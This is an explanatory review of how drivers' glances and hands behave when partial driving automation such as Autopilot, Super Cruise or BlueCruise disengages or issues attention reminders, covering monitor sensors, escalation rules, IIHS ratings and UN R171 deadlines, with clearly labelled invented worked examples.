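# Where drivers look and what their hands do when partial automation ends or asks for attention

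## Partial automation, disengagements and what the cameras record

Partial driving automation continuously steers a car and controls its speed, while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road and stepping in. Examples are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. The usual taxonomy, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), classifies partial automation as Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 car keeps itself centred in the lane, holds a set speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle, whereas a Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, but not both. Adaptive cruise control is the speed control on its own.

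Rau, Russell and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, quote an earlier edition of the SAE standard, under which the driver "at all times" performs the rest of the driving task, supervises the automation, intervenes when safety requires it and decides whether the automation should be on. The international approval rules for these systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), also give the driver this responsibility. They warn that the better the system works, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less the driver may supervise. Cars with partial automation therefore have monitors and attention reminders, which are alerts telling the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road.

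### How the automation ends

A disengagement occurs when the automation stops steering or stops controlling the car altogether. In a driver-initiated disengagement, the driver brakes, steers, or uses a button or stalk. Under the UN rules, braking harder than the system does cancels its speed control until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control only temporarily, and turning the wheel overrides the steering.

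Some of these endings may be accidental. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an analysis of two drivers' trips with Autopilot, found that even small wheel movements and speed changes ended the automation, so a driver who meant only to nudge the wheel could end up steering. Researchers also select which driver-initiated endings to study. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 of them, all non-critical, so it describes drivers who did not have to take over in a hurry.

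In a system-initiated disengagement, the car asks the driver to take over because the automation can no longer continue, for example because the lane markings have disappeared or a sensor has failed. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) also separates driver-initiated from system-initiated disengagements, but its system-initiated category includes those that occur when the monitor registers too little vigilance. These have a different cause and belong with escalation, in which unanswered reminders grow stronger until the car slows down, and with lockout, in which the driver loses access to the automation for a set time or the rest of the drive.

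Either kind of ending can be partial. The steering may stop while adaptive cruise control continues, leaving a Level 1 car that still brakes for traffic but no longer follows the lane. When the driver switches the whole system off, the UN rules forbid any other continuous steering or speed control from taking over by itself. But if the driver steers against the system, or one feature fails, the other feature can keep running. Studies do not always distinguish partial endings from full ones. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla drivers, uses "Autopilot off" for both manual driving and driving with cruise control alone.

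"Disengagement" can refer to a lapse by the driver or to the automation being switched off. Mueller and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for distraction, drowsiness and inattention. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* applies it to drivers who handle electronics or take their hands off the wheel. In the UN regulation, "driver disengagement" means the system has found that the driver is currently unable to follow the road and intervene. *UN R171* (2026), a proposed amendment from the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, keeps that usage. "More disengagement" can therefore mean that drivers looked away more or that they took back control more often, which is close to the opposite. It is safer to keep the word for the automation and call the driver's lapse inattention.

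### What a naturalistic study records

A naturalistic study records people in their ordinary driving, with no staged events. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, contrast it with an on-road experiment, where someone in the car tells the driver what to do and when. Their project pointed cameras at the driver's face, the cabin, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument cluster. A logger recorded speed, pedal use and the state of the automation from the car's internal data network. Rau and colleagues used a similar setup, with one camera filming the driver's hands and lap from over the shoulder and another filming the footwell. For a newer US government study, Fincannon and Weaver, in *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems*, describe plans to record 144 drivers in six car models for up to 18 months each, using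 an eye-tracking monitor as well as cameras.

The driving in these recordings is not quite ordinary, because many participants are paid, attend a training session first and drive a car on loan. The first weeks therefore also show them getting used to an unfamiliar car.

The cameras record too much video for people to watch in full. Fridman and colleagues had 2.2 billion frames of face video alone, and used computer vision because coding them by hand would have cost too much. Most studies of disengagements and reminders instead search the vehicle data for the event and have trained people label each frame in only a short window around it, commonly from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after. One label gives the area the driver is looking at, such as the road ahead, mirrors, display or lap. Another gives the number of hands on the wheel. Both are needed because neither can be reliably inferred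 from the other. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018), an early case study of Autopilot, found no relation between where drivers looked and whether their hands were on the wheel.

Mueller and colleagues count any touch as a hand on the wheel, even if the hand only rests there and could hardly steer. A second annotator checked a random 30% of the windows and a lead annotator another 10%, which guards against careless coding but can't make up for poor video. Darkness and sunglasses hid the eyes in about a third of the windows around the mildest reminders and in 11 of the 16 around lockouts, the rarest and most serious events.

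Every figure taken from the window depends on the window's length and on the moment chosen as time zero. Rau and colleagues used 15-second windows and caution that their high count of secondary tasks (anything other than driving, such as eating or using a phone) is not comparable with earlier work based on 6-second windows. A longer window gives a driver more time to pick something up. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 20-second clips centred on the logged disengagement. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had acted before the system logged off, so the log marks the end of the automation and not the start of the driver's response. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is too short to matter for glances. When the car issues a request or a reminder, its onset is a clearer time zero.

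### One window, worked through

Suppose a car on a motorway can no longer detect the lane markings and prompts the driver to take over. The driver has both hands off the wheel and a phone in their lap. At 30 frames per second, a 20-second window holds 600 frames. The coding below is invented.

| Seconds from the request | Driver looks at | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| −10.0 to −6.0 | road ahead | 120 |
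| −6.0 to −5.0 | left mirror | 30 |
| −5.0 to −2.0 | road ahead | 90 |
| −2.0 to 0.5 | phone | 75 |
| 0.5 to 2.0 | display | 45 |
| 2.0 to 4.0 | road ahead | 60 |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | display | 30 |
| 5.0 to 8.0 | road ahead | 90 |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | rear-view mirror | 15 |
| 8.5 to 10.0 | road ahead | 45 |

If only the road ahead counts as on-road, the driver's eyes are on the road for 405 of the 600 frames (67.5%). The other 195 frames (6.5 seconds) make up four off-road glances: 1.0 second at a mirror, 4.0 seconds at the phone and then the display, 1.0 second at the display again, and 0.5 seconds at a mirror. Their mean length is about 1.6 seconds. A coder who starts a new glance whenever the eyes change area would split the 4.0-second glance in two and count five, with a mean of 1.3 seconds.

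*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) recounts that US guidelines on in-car displays limit a single glance away from the road ahead to two seconds. Both means are within that limit, but the stretch from phone to display, which matters most, is twice the limit.

If a hand first touches the wheel 42 frames after the request, in video recorded at 30 frames per second, the time to first hand on wheel is 42 ÷ 30, or 1.4 seconds. In this example, the driver is still reading the display at that moment and does not look at the road until 2.0 seconds after the request. The measure is undefined for a driver who was already touching the wheel. Mueller and colleagues excluded such cases from their version of the measure, as well as cases in which the driver did not touch the wheel before the alert ended, so their average describes only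 drivers who started hands-free and responded in time.

Now change what counts as road.

| Counted as road | Whole window | 10 s before | 10 s after | Mean off-road glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead only | 67.5% | 70% | 65% | 1.6 s |
| Road ahead and mirrors | 75% | 80% | 70% | 2.5 s |
| Road ahead, mirrors and display | 87.5% | 80% | 95% | 2.5 s |

Counting mirror glances as on-road raises the share of time on road, but it also raises the mean length of off-road glances, because the short mirror checks drop out of the average. Counting the display as on-road changes the direction of the result. For the same video, the driver's measured attention to the road falls after the request under the first two definitions but rises by 15 percentage points under the third.

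Studies classify glances differently. Mueller and colleagues count mirrors and side windows as on-road and put the display in a separate category. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, sorts glances into "on-path" and "off-path". The UN rules for driver monitors exclude the dashboard and instrument panel from the areas relevant to driving, whereas Rau and colleagues regard glances at the panel as consistent with supervision, since it shows whether the automation is on and whether it is tracking the lane. Glances in the Tesla Model 3 are even harder to classify, because one central screen shows the speed, the state of Autopilot, the map and the entertainment, and a coder cannot tell which of them the driver is reading. If a study reports display glances separately, readers can at least calculate the on-road total with and without them.

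### Supervision or compliance

When a driver puts a hand on the wheel after a reminder, the driver may be supervising, which means watching the road and the automation in order to detect problems and intervene. Or the driver may be complying, which means doing what the monitor accepts as attention, whether or not the driver is also supervising. We would expect the cameras to record different behavior in each case.

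A supervising driver looks back at the road because some time has passed since the last look or because something ahead has changed, so the driver's attention should often return before any reminder. If the driver is only complying with reminders, it should return after one. Video excerpts selected around reminders are poor evidence of whether a driver is supervising or only complying, because they cover only cases where the monitor had not registered the driver's attention in time. Unprompted returns are elsewhere in the recording. A reminder also doesn't prove that the driver had stopped watching, since a sensor that measures turning force can miss a hand resting on the wheel.

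Drivers' behavior after the reminder stops is easier to observe. A driver who is supervising the road has no reason to look away just because an icon has gone out, whereas one who is only complying with the reminder will drop the hand from the wheel and pick the phone back up. Mueller and colleagues collected directly relevant data by timing how long drivers kept a hand on the wheel after the alerts ended, but a 10-second window cannot distinguish a driver who stays attentive for 15 seconds from one who stays attentive for an hour.

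The timing of off-road glances can also help test whether drivers are supervising the car or only complying with reminders. Morando found that drivers' glances depended closely on the driving context, including whether they were following another car and how light it was. If drivers supervise, off-road glances should become shorter and rarer when the road demands more. If they only comply, glances should follow the timing of the reminders and lengthen towards the limit the monitor allows. Mueller and colleagues explain that, with practice, drivers could learn how long they have before the alerts become unpleasant, so first reminders would become more frequent and escalated ones rarer. But a driver may well save the phone for an empty road and also know the timing of the reminders, in which case both patterns would appear in the same data.

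Where a driver looks after an alert is the least clear of the signs. Looking at traffic and mirrors suggests that the driver is supervising the car. Looking at the display suggests that the driver is checking whether the message has gone away, but a driver who wants to know whether the car is still steering has to look there too. Whether the driver looks at the road next, and for how long, helps to tell these apart.

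Drivers can also supervise the car without complying with its alerts. Rau and colleagues describe drivers who deliberately kept their hands off the wheel to see how long the alert would last. They did this in light traffic and clear weather, while looking ahead and paying attention, so they were plausibly still supervising. Conversely, a driver with a hand on the wheel and eyes forward but thoughts elsewhere would pass every check described here. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and UNECE says much the same of the monitors its regulation requires.

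An ISO technical specification for Level 2 cars, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management*, divides a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. Video of the face and hands is decent evidence of availability and weaker evidence of engagement. It shows little about intention until the driver acts, so researchers who want to study intention have to stage a hazard or ask the driver.

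## What attention monitors detect and how reminders escalate

A car's attention monitor measures a physical stand-in for attention, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's face. It has only one or two sensors and a few seconds, while a person coding the video afterwards can see the driver's face, hands and lap and can replay the moment.

### Sensors in the steering wheel

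A steering-torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel. The 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied used one, and it registered a hand only if the driver moved the wheel. On a straight road with the automation steering well, an attentive driver has no reason to move the wheel, so they may get the same reminder as a driver holding a phone in both hands. Since small wheel movements can end Autopilot, the driver has to turn the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect it without taking over the steering.

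An occasional nudge of the wheel is enough to satisfy a torque sensor, and the driver can give one without looking at the road. The nudge may not even need a hand, a possibility that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, tests for. Under its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a tester straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds to one side of the wheel, switches on the automation and then holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. If the weight's pull switches the automation off, the tester moves the weight or makes it lighter. The car passes if it issues an alert within 15 seconds despite the weight.

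A touch-sensitive wheel detects contact, usually through the change in electrical capacitance when a hand touches the rim. It can register a still hand that a torque sensor misses, so it should produce fewer needless reminders. But a hand resting on the rim is enough to satisfy it, and like the torque sensor, it does not detect where the driver is looking.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Wheel sensors are of little use when a car permits hands-free driving, so the car needs a camera pointed at the driver. A head-pose camera estimates which way the driver's head is turned and tilted. General Motors' Super Cruise uses such a camera, as Gershon, Mehler and Reimer describe in *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*.

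Head pose does not show when a driver's eyes move but the head stays still. In one IIHS test, the driver lowers head and eyes together to look at the centre of the steering wheel, and in another the driver lowers only the eyes. We expect a monitor that uses head pose alone to respond to the first and miss the second. A driver can avoid an alert from such a monitor by facing the windscreen, even while reading a phone, if the phone is high enough to read from that position.

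A gaze camera estimates where the driver's eyes are pointing. The UNECE rules for partial automation require systems to monitor at least gaze, but allow head posture as a substitute when the system cannot determine gaze or when head posture shows inattention sooner. Subaru's DriverFocus, a system in consumer cars, also works when the driver is steering. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) describes an infrared camera above the central screen that monitors the eyes and head for distraction, and eye closure and blinking for drowsiness. A distracted driver gets three beeps and a message to keep eyes on the road, which may come sooner if there is an obstacle ahead. The distraction warnings are inactive while the turn signal is on or the car is reversing, because a careful driver looks sideways or backwards then.

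Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 Subaru owners about the alerts. Drivers who recalled an alert when they were not distracted most often said they had been changing lanes (52%), which suggests that many had looked across before signalling, or had not signalled at all. This is a real weakness of gaze monitoring, because checking the next lane and looking at the scenery can involve the same eye movement. But 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. In these cases the camera correctly detected that their eyes had left the road, but the drivers didn't regard this as distraction. Only 1.7% of the owners whom Subaru invited completed the survey, so the percentages are a rough guide.

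Light, posture and differences in people's faces can also cause errors. Sunglasses cause enough problems that IIHS forbids its testers to wear them in eye-tracking tests.

Even a perfect gaze camera would miss a driver who is looking ahead and thinking about something else. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety campaign group, makes this its main objection to hands-free driving.

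A gaze camera system can also count a driver as attentive after a very short glance. Under the UN rules, a driver who has looked away counts as visually attentive again after looking back at a relevant area for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. A driver reading a message could in principle look up for a fifth of a second every few seconds and never receive a reminder. To prevent this, the rules require manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look back or issuing the next request at once. Manufacturers choose the strategy, so two approved cars may respond differently to the same driver.

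Cameras that track the driver's gaze and head can also miss what the hands are doing. In hands-free driving the hands may be off the wheel, but the driver still has to be able to grab it. IIHS therefore expects an alert when the driver is holding the foam block, even in hands-free mode with eyes on the road. A gaze camera alone would not meet this standard, because it would not detect that the driver's hands are full.

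### From an icon to a stopped car

Whatever the sensor, most cars respond to apparent inattention in a similar order. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual design:

1. The car shows a visual cue, typically an icon or a line of text that tells the driver to hold the wheel, turn it slightly or look at the road.
2. If the driver does not respond, the cue changes colour, grows or flashes, and the car adds a sound or a vibration, which can itself become stronger or more frequent.
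3. If there is still no response, some cars slow to a crawl or a complete stop. Most of these keep steering meanwhile, so as not to leave the lane, and some place an emergency call.
4. Once the driver has taken back control, some cars impose a lockout.

On most systems the driver can cancel the escalation at any point by resuming control. If a lockout turned off automated steering before the driver had taken the wheel, nobody would be steering, so IIHS requires the automation to keep supporting the car until the driver has resumed control.

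Designers start with a mild reminder partly to avoid annoying drivers and partly to avoid startling them, since a startled driver might swerve or brake hard. An icon is often enough, because the driver may already be paying attention and only need to move a hand, as when a torque sensor fails to detect a still grip. But a driver looking at their lap won't see an icon, so later reminders add sound and vibration. People are also more likely to respond when an alert reaches several senses at once.

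Under the UN rules, the first request to put hands on the wheel may be a visual message alone. A request to look at the road must combine the visual message with a sound, a vibration or another signal from the start, unless the system can confirm that the driver has seen the message.

The slowdown makes a possible collision less severe if the driver has fallen ill or asleep, and it gives a driver who is ignoring the alerts a physical reason to take over. The response has to suit both drivers because the monitor cannot tell them apart. Lockout is aimed only at drivers who ignore the alerts. Regular users of partial automation find it far more unpleasant than the early reminders, which they describe as mildly annoying.

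Real systems do not always go through every step. In the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot had four alert stages but could skip the early or middle ones, depending on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road. Researchers who count "first reminders" are therefore counting alerts of different strengths, unless they separate the sequences.

### Super Cruise as a worked case

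Super Cruise operates only on limited-access highways that GM has mapped, where the driver can keep both hands off the wheel without triggering a reminder. When the head-pose camera indicates that the driver has been facing away from the road for too long, the car starts a series of escalating alerts, which Gershon and colleagues describe as visual, audible and vibrating.

The grades in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a table of results for 14 systems, put outer limits on the timing. Super Cruise, in the 2023–24 GMC Sierra, earned the top grade for both its reminders and its emergency procedures. Suppose a driver looks down at the centre of the wheel and picks up a phone-sized object with both hands, as in the IIHS test. To earn those grades, the car has to do the following:

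| Time from the moment the driver looks down | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Issued an alert in two forms, such as a light and a sound |
| 20 seconds | Added a third form of alert, or begun the emergency slowdown |
| 35 seconds | Begun the emergency slowdown |
| During the emergency procedure | Sent a call for help |
| After the driver resumes control | Locked the driver out until the next restart |

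These are upper limits, and the car's own intervals may be shorter. Because Super Cruise works only on mapped roads, the protocol also requires IIHS to verify the reminder test with the manufacturer. For every car, the protocol relies on manufacturers for details of emergency calls and lockout. No other system in the table earned the top grade for emergency procedures.

Yet Super Cruise, which has a camera pointed at the driver's head, got the lowest grade, poor, for monitoring the driver. The scoring may explain this. A car gets no credit for tracking the eyes or head unless it responds properly when a tester covers the camera with foil, and in at least one of two tests in which cheesecloth covers the driver's face. A camera could therefore follow the head well and still earn nothing. The published grades don't separate the individual tests, so we can't tell from them which one lost Super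 Cruise its credit.

The two grades are more useful together than alone for interpreting glance data. Super Cruise responds firmly once the camera detects a lapse, but a driver who lowers only their eyes might not trigger the reminders. A stretch of Super Cruise driving without reminders is therefore weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

### The UN time limits

UN Regulation No. 171 is a condition of approval, unlike the IIHS ratings, which have no legal force. The original 2024 text requires a car to monitor both hands and eyes, and the automation may not become active unless the car can do so. Above 10 km/h, its deadlines add up as follows, in seconds from the start of the lapse:

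| Stage | Eyes away from relevant areas | Hands off, eyes not confirmed as attentive | Hands off, eyes confirmed as attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Order to take direct control | 13 | no separate deadline | no separate deadline |
| Start of the response to an unavailable driver | 18 | 25 | 30 |

The last row marks when the car starts to act as though nobody can drive. According to the regulation's introduction, it will then bring itself to a complete stop. Manufacturers may escalate faster, skip stages or combine them. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in the first five seconds and 650 metres in eighteen.

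During the first two stages of the eyes-on sequence, the driver only has to look back at the road. After the order to take control, the driver must steer without assistance, or steer and control the speed, depending on the alert.

The UN limits on how long a driver can look away are stricter than those of IIHS, which gives full marks for a slowdown that begins 35 seconds after the driver looks down. IIHS is stricter about lockout. It calls for lockout after a single emergency slowdown, whereas the UN text requires it, at a minimum, only when prolonged inattention has led to more than one such response in the same drive.

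The hands-off columns of the table no longer apply to every car. The 2024 text left the paragraphs on hands-free driving blank, but WP.29 later adopted a first series of amendments that lets approved systems skip hands-on requests. A second series followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The second series covers manoeuvres that the car starts itself, including during hands-free phases, and strengthens the rules on monitoring and warnings. ETSC summarises the result as hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all types of road.

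A proposal under review in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' index of regulatory papers, would expand hands-free driving by letting systems withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The carmakers' draft defines these as roads with at least two lanes and a physical barrier between directions, but without a ban on pedestrians and cyclists. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring in the second series but had reservations because longer hands-off driving and self-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. During hands-free driving, attention monitoring relies mostly on the gaze camera.

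Since 7 July 2026, every new car, lorry and bus sold in the European Union, with or without partial automation, must be able to detect when the driver is visually distracted, according to Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026). Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, expects this to make cabin cameras and sensors essential. Cox and colleagues note that drivers in the United States, by contrast, usually cannot turn on a camera monitor unless partial automation is running.

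### How Ford, GM and Tesla compare

IIHS started rating safeguards because it sees risks in partial automation without a proven safety benefit to offset them. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that Jessica Jermakian, the institute's head of vehicle research, repeated in June 2026 that its data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems in its table acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor, and gave none a good grade for driver monitoring. Alexandra Mueller, who led the programme, said in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that the shortcomings vary from system to system. The grades for the three manufacturers whose drivers researchers have studied most show this variation.

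| System and model years | Driver monitoring | Reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Total demerits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise, 2023–24 | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2021–24 | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2021–23 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), 2021–23 | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 | Poor |

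The totals use the protocol's demerit scale and include three smaller categories not shown here. The overall grade is a bad guide to monitoring. BlueCruise detected inattention better than Super Cruise but got a worse overall grade because it lost 50 points on safety features, a category that covers seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane-departure systems. Without that loss, it would have been rated acceptable.

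IIHS checks whether a system monitors the driver's eyes, head and hands, and BlueCruise's acceptable monitoring grade means that it passed two of these three checks. It most likely failed the one for hands, since a hands-free system would have to detect that the driver is holding something to pass. Ford's hands-on system in the same Mustang Mach-E got the same monitoring grade.

IIHS graded Autopilot's reminders poor because, in at least one of three trials, a driver with head down and both hands occupied went 15 seconds without an alert in two forms. The UN rules allow five seconds before the first eyes-on request. IIHS tested both Tesla systems on software from 2023, and the grades may no longer describe the cars, since Tesla regularly changes the software over the air. Mueller and colleagues list 12 software versions in their study cars alone.

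The largest change since that study is in the sensor. The Model 3s had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot's monitoring did not use it, and IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* confirms that the system then relied only on torque in the wheel. The month of recordings therefore shows how people adapted to a monitor they could satisfy by nudging the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla has since moved towards using the cabin camera. With a working gaze camera, drivers who have learned to nudge the wheel while reading a phone would have to learn something else. They might look up more often or only look up briefly, but the older recordings cannot show which.

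## Glances and hands when the driver ends the automation

Drivers end partial automation far more often than the car does. In a month of recorded driving with Super Cruise, the system handed control back in less than 1% of all transfers, according to Automotive News' *MIT study sheds light on how real-life drivers actually use GM's Super Cruise* (2021). Driver-initiated disengagements are therefore easy to find in recordings of ordinary driving. Each one shows the same person with the automation on and, seconds later, with it off. But the driver picks the moment, often because something else is about to change, such as an exit coming up, so the seconds before and after a takeover differ in more than the automation.

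### Tesla owners before and after Autopilot

An MIT project set up by Fridman and colleagues has recorded Tesla drivers since 2016. Alberto Morando and his co-authors published three papers on what Tesla owners do around the time Autopilot ends. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (2020), Morando, Gershon and colleagues found that off-road glances fell from 36% with Autopilot on to 24% after it ended. Drivers had no hands on the wheel before 33% of the disengagements.

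The drop from 36% to 24% probably understates the change in where drivers looked. In a later paper, the same team counts glances at mirrors as off-road but driving-related, and drivers make more of them once they are steering. To use invented numbers, if mirrors and side windows accounted for 6 of the 36 points before the takeover and 12 of the 24 after it, glances at everything else would have fallen from 30% to 12%, a drop of 18 points rather than 12.

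The figure for hands is harder to interpret. It could mean that most drivers let go of the wheel some of the time, or that some drivers let go nearly all the time. Shutko and colleagues found the second pattern in their early Autopilot case study, where one group of drivers mostly kept their hands on the wheel and another mostly kept them off. (They called the second group "supervisors", which assumes that those drivers were watching the road.) If the MIT owners split in the same way, whether a driver's hands are off the wheel before a takeover mostly depends on the kind of driver, and we can infer little from it about the driver's attention at that moment. A hand returning to the wheel is also weak evidence of attention, because drivers need to hold the wheel to steer.

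### From switching on to switching off

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) tested the common worry that drivers using partial automation become less attentive as the minutes pass. They followed 16 Tesla owners on highways with free-flowing traffic, from when the drivers switched Autopilot on to when they ended it. Inattention and hands-free driving rose as soon as Autopilot came on, then stayed level until the disengagement approached, when they changed again.

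Inattention did not keep climbing within a single stretch of Autopilot, which is evidence that boredom was not gradually wearing down the drivers' supervision. Instead, they seem to have switched between one way of driving with Autopilot and another without it. They owned their cars, so they may have formed the habit long before. People in their first week with the car might behave differently, and inattention could still change slowly over months even if it stays level within a trip.

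Easier driving may explain some of the immediate rise. Drivers tend to switch the automation on when driving gets easy, and they might glance around more then anyway. Restricting the study to free-flowing traffic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a driver who has just joined the highway and settled into a lane has less to do than a minute earlier, even without Autopilot.

The lower off-road share after the takeover suggests that drivers were returning their eyes to the road in the seconds before it. If so, those seconds are among the more attentive parts of a stretch with Autopilot, and the 36% in the 2020 figures would be too low for the middle of the stretch.

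### A model that generates glances

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 non-critical highway takeovers to build a model that generates artificial glances. The model has a distribution of glance durations for each area a driver can look at, and a set of probabilities for where the eyes go next. It generates a sequence by drawing a duration for the current glance, drawing the next area, and repeating.

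This simplified version has three areas. It doesn't need exact realism, so I invented the numbers, apart from one constraint explained below. I model the duration of a glance as *T* = *m* × e^(*σz*), where *m* is the median duration, *σ* controls how widely durations spread around it, and *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The durations are never negative and a few are very long, roughly like those of real glances.

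| Area | Median *m* | *σ*, Autopilot on | *σ*, Autopilot off | Chance of being next after the road, on | Chance of being next after the road, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 2.0 s | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Down or centre stack | 1.1 s | 0.77 | 0.34 | 70% | 40% |
| Mirrors and side windows | 0.6 s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30% | 60% |

"Down or centre stack" covers the lap, a phone held low and the central screen. To keep the example short, the eyes always return to the road after an off-road glance. With Autopilot on, a draw between 0 and 0.70 sends the eyes from the road to the centre stack, and a higher draw sends them to a mirror or window. Ten seconds might then look like this:

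| Glance | Area | Draw *z* | Duration | Draw for next area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road ahead | 0.25 | 2.4 s | 0.35, so centre stack |
| 2 | Centre stack | 1.00 | 2.4 s | back to the road |
| 3 | Road ahead | −0.50 | 1.3 s | 0.82, so mirror |
| 4 | Mirror | 0.00 | 0.6 s | back to the road |
| 5 | Road ahead | 0.70 | 3.5 s, cut off at the takeover | – |

The simulated driver looks away for 3.0 of the 10 seconds, including one glance longer than two seconds. With Autopilot off, the same draw of 1.00 would give a centre-stack glance of 1.5 seconds. A researcher can generate thousands of these sequences, make a simulated car ahead brake at random moments, and count how often the driver was looking down. The paper proposes this sort of use, as a reference for safety assessments and for designing systems that manage the driver's attention.

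Estimating the real numbers is harder because each driver contributes many glances. Ten glances from one person who likes to read long messages are not ten independent pieces of evidence about drivers. Morando and his co-authors therefore used Bayesian generalized linear mixed models. "Mixed" means that the model estimates effects shared by all drivers and an offset for each driver. In outline, the logarithm of a typical glance duration is a baseline for the area, plus an effect of Autopilot, plus the driver's offset. The model pulls the offset of a driver with few glances towards zero, so that a few odd glances can't make that driver look extreme. "Generalized" means that the outcome doesn't have to follow a bell curve, so the model can handle skewed durations and choices between areas.

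"Bayesian" means that each estimate is a probability distribution. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza used the same family of models for drivers who alternate their gaze between the road and something else. They summarised each estimate with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

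A model made only of durations and transitions leaves out the traffic. It also treats the last seconds before a takeover like any other seconds with Autopilot on, unless it includes the time left until the takeover as an input. The 16-owner study suggests that the timing matters, because drivers changed their behavior as the takeover approached.

### Long glances and what did not make up for them

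With Autopilot on, drivers' longest and most frequent off-road glances were down or to the centre stack, and 22% of these exceeded two seconds. The share was only 4% with Autopilot off, according to ScienceAlert, a news site that reported on the paper. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances off the road while Autopilot was on, including fewer mirror checks, although one hope for partial automation is that drivers who no longer have to steer will have more time to check the surrounding traffic.

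The duration of on-road glances hardly differed between the two conditions, so the drivers were not making up for long glances away by looking at the road for longer in between. Longer looks at the road could have helped, because after three seconds of reading it takes some time to work out where the other cars have gone.

*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, traces the two-second threshold to the 100-Car study, an earlier naturalistic study in which single glances of more than two seconds significantly raised the risk of a crash. The review also cites a later and larger dataset in which shorter glances preceded most rear-end crashes. Short glances are much more common, so they can precede most crashes even if each one is less dangerous. Both results come from drivers who were mostly steering for themselves. A car that keeps its lane and brakes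 for traffic should make many long glances harmless, but the Autopilot model contains no measure of crashes, so we can't use it to estimate how many.

Drivers sometimes look at a central screen to supervise the automation. That is a less convincing explanation for these glances in a Model S or Model X than in a Model 3, because the older cars have a separate instrument panel behind the wheel that shows the speed and the state of Autopilot.

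In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) give another pair of figures for the same result. They report that in the Autopilot study, mean glance duration rose by 0.3 seconds and the proportion of glances over two seconds rose by 425%. They give these figures while discussing glances down and to the centre stack, so the figures may not apply to off-road glances in general.

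A rise of 425% means 5.25 times as many, and 22% divided by 5.25 is 4.2%, which rounds to the 4% in ScienceAlert. It's clearer to say the share rose by 18 percentage points, because a small starting value makes a percentage increase look large. Ebel and colleagues are the only source for the 0.3 seconds, which appears in neither the paper's abstract nor ScienceAlert's account, but it is compatible with the other figures. The values of *σ* for the centre stack in the example above were chosen to give 22% and 4% of glances over two seconds. With those values, the mean rises by about 0.3 seconds, from 1.17 to 1.48, while the median stays at 1.1. The typical glance may therefore have changed very little, and a minority of very long glances may account for most of the difference.

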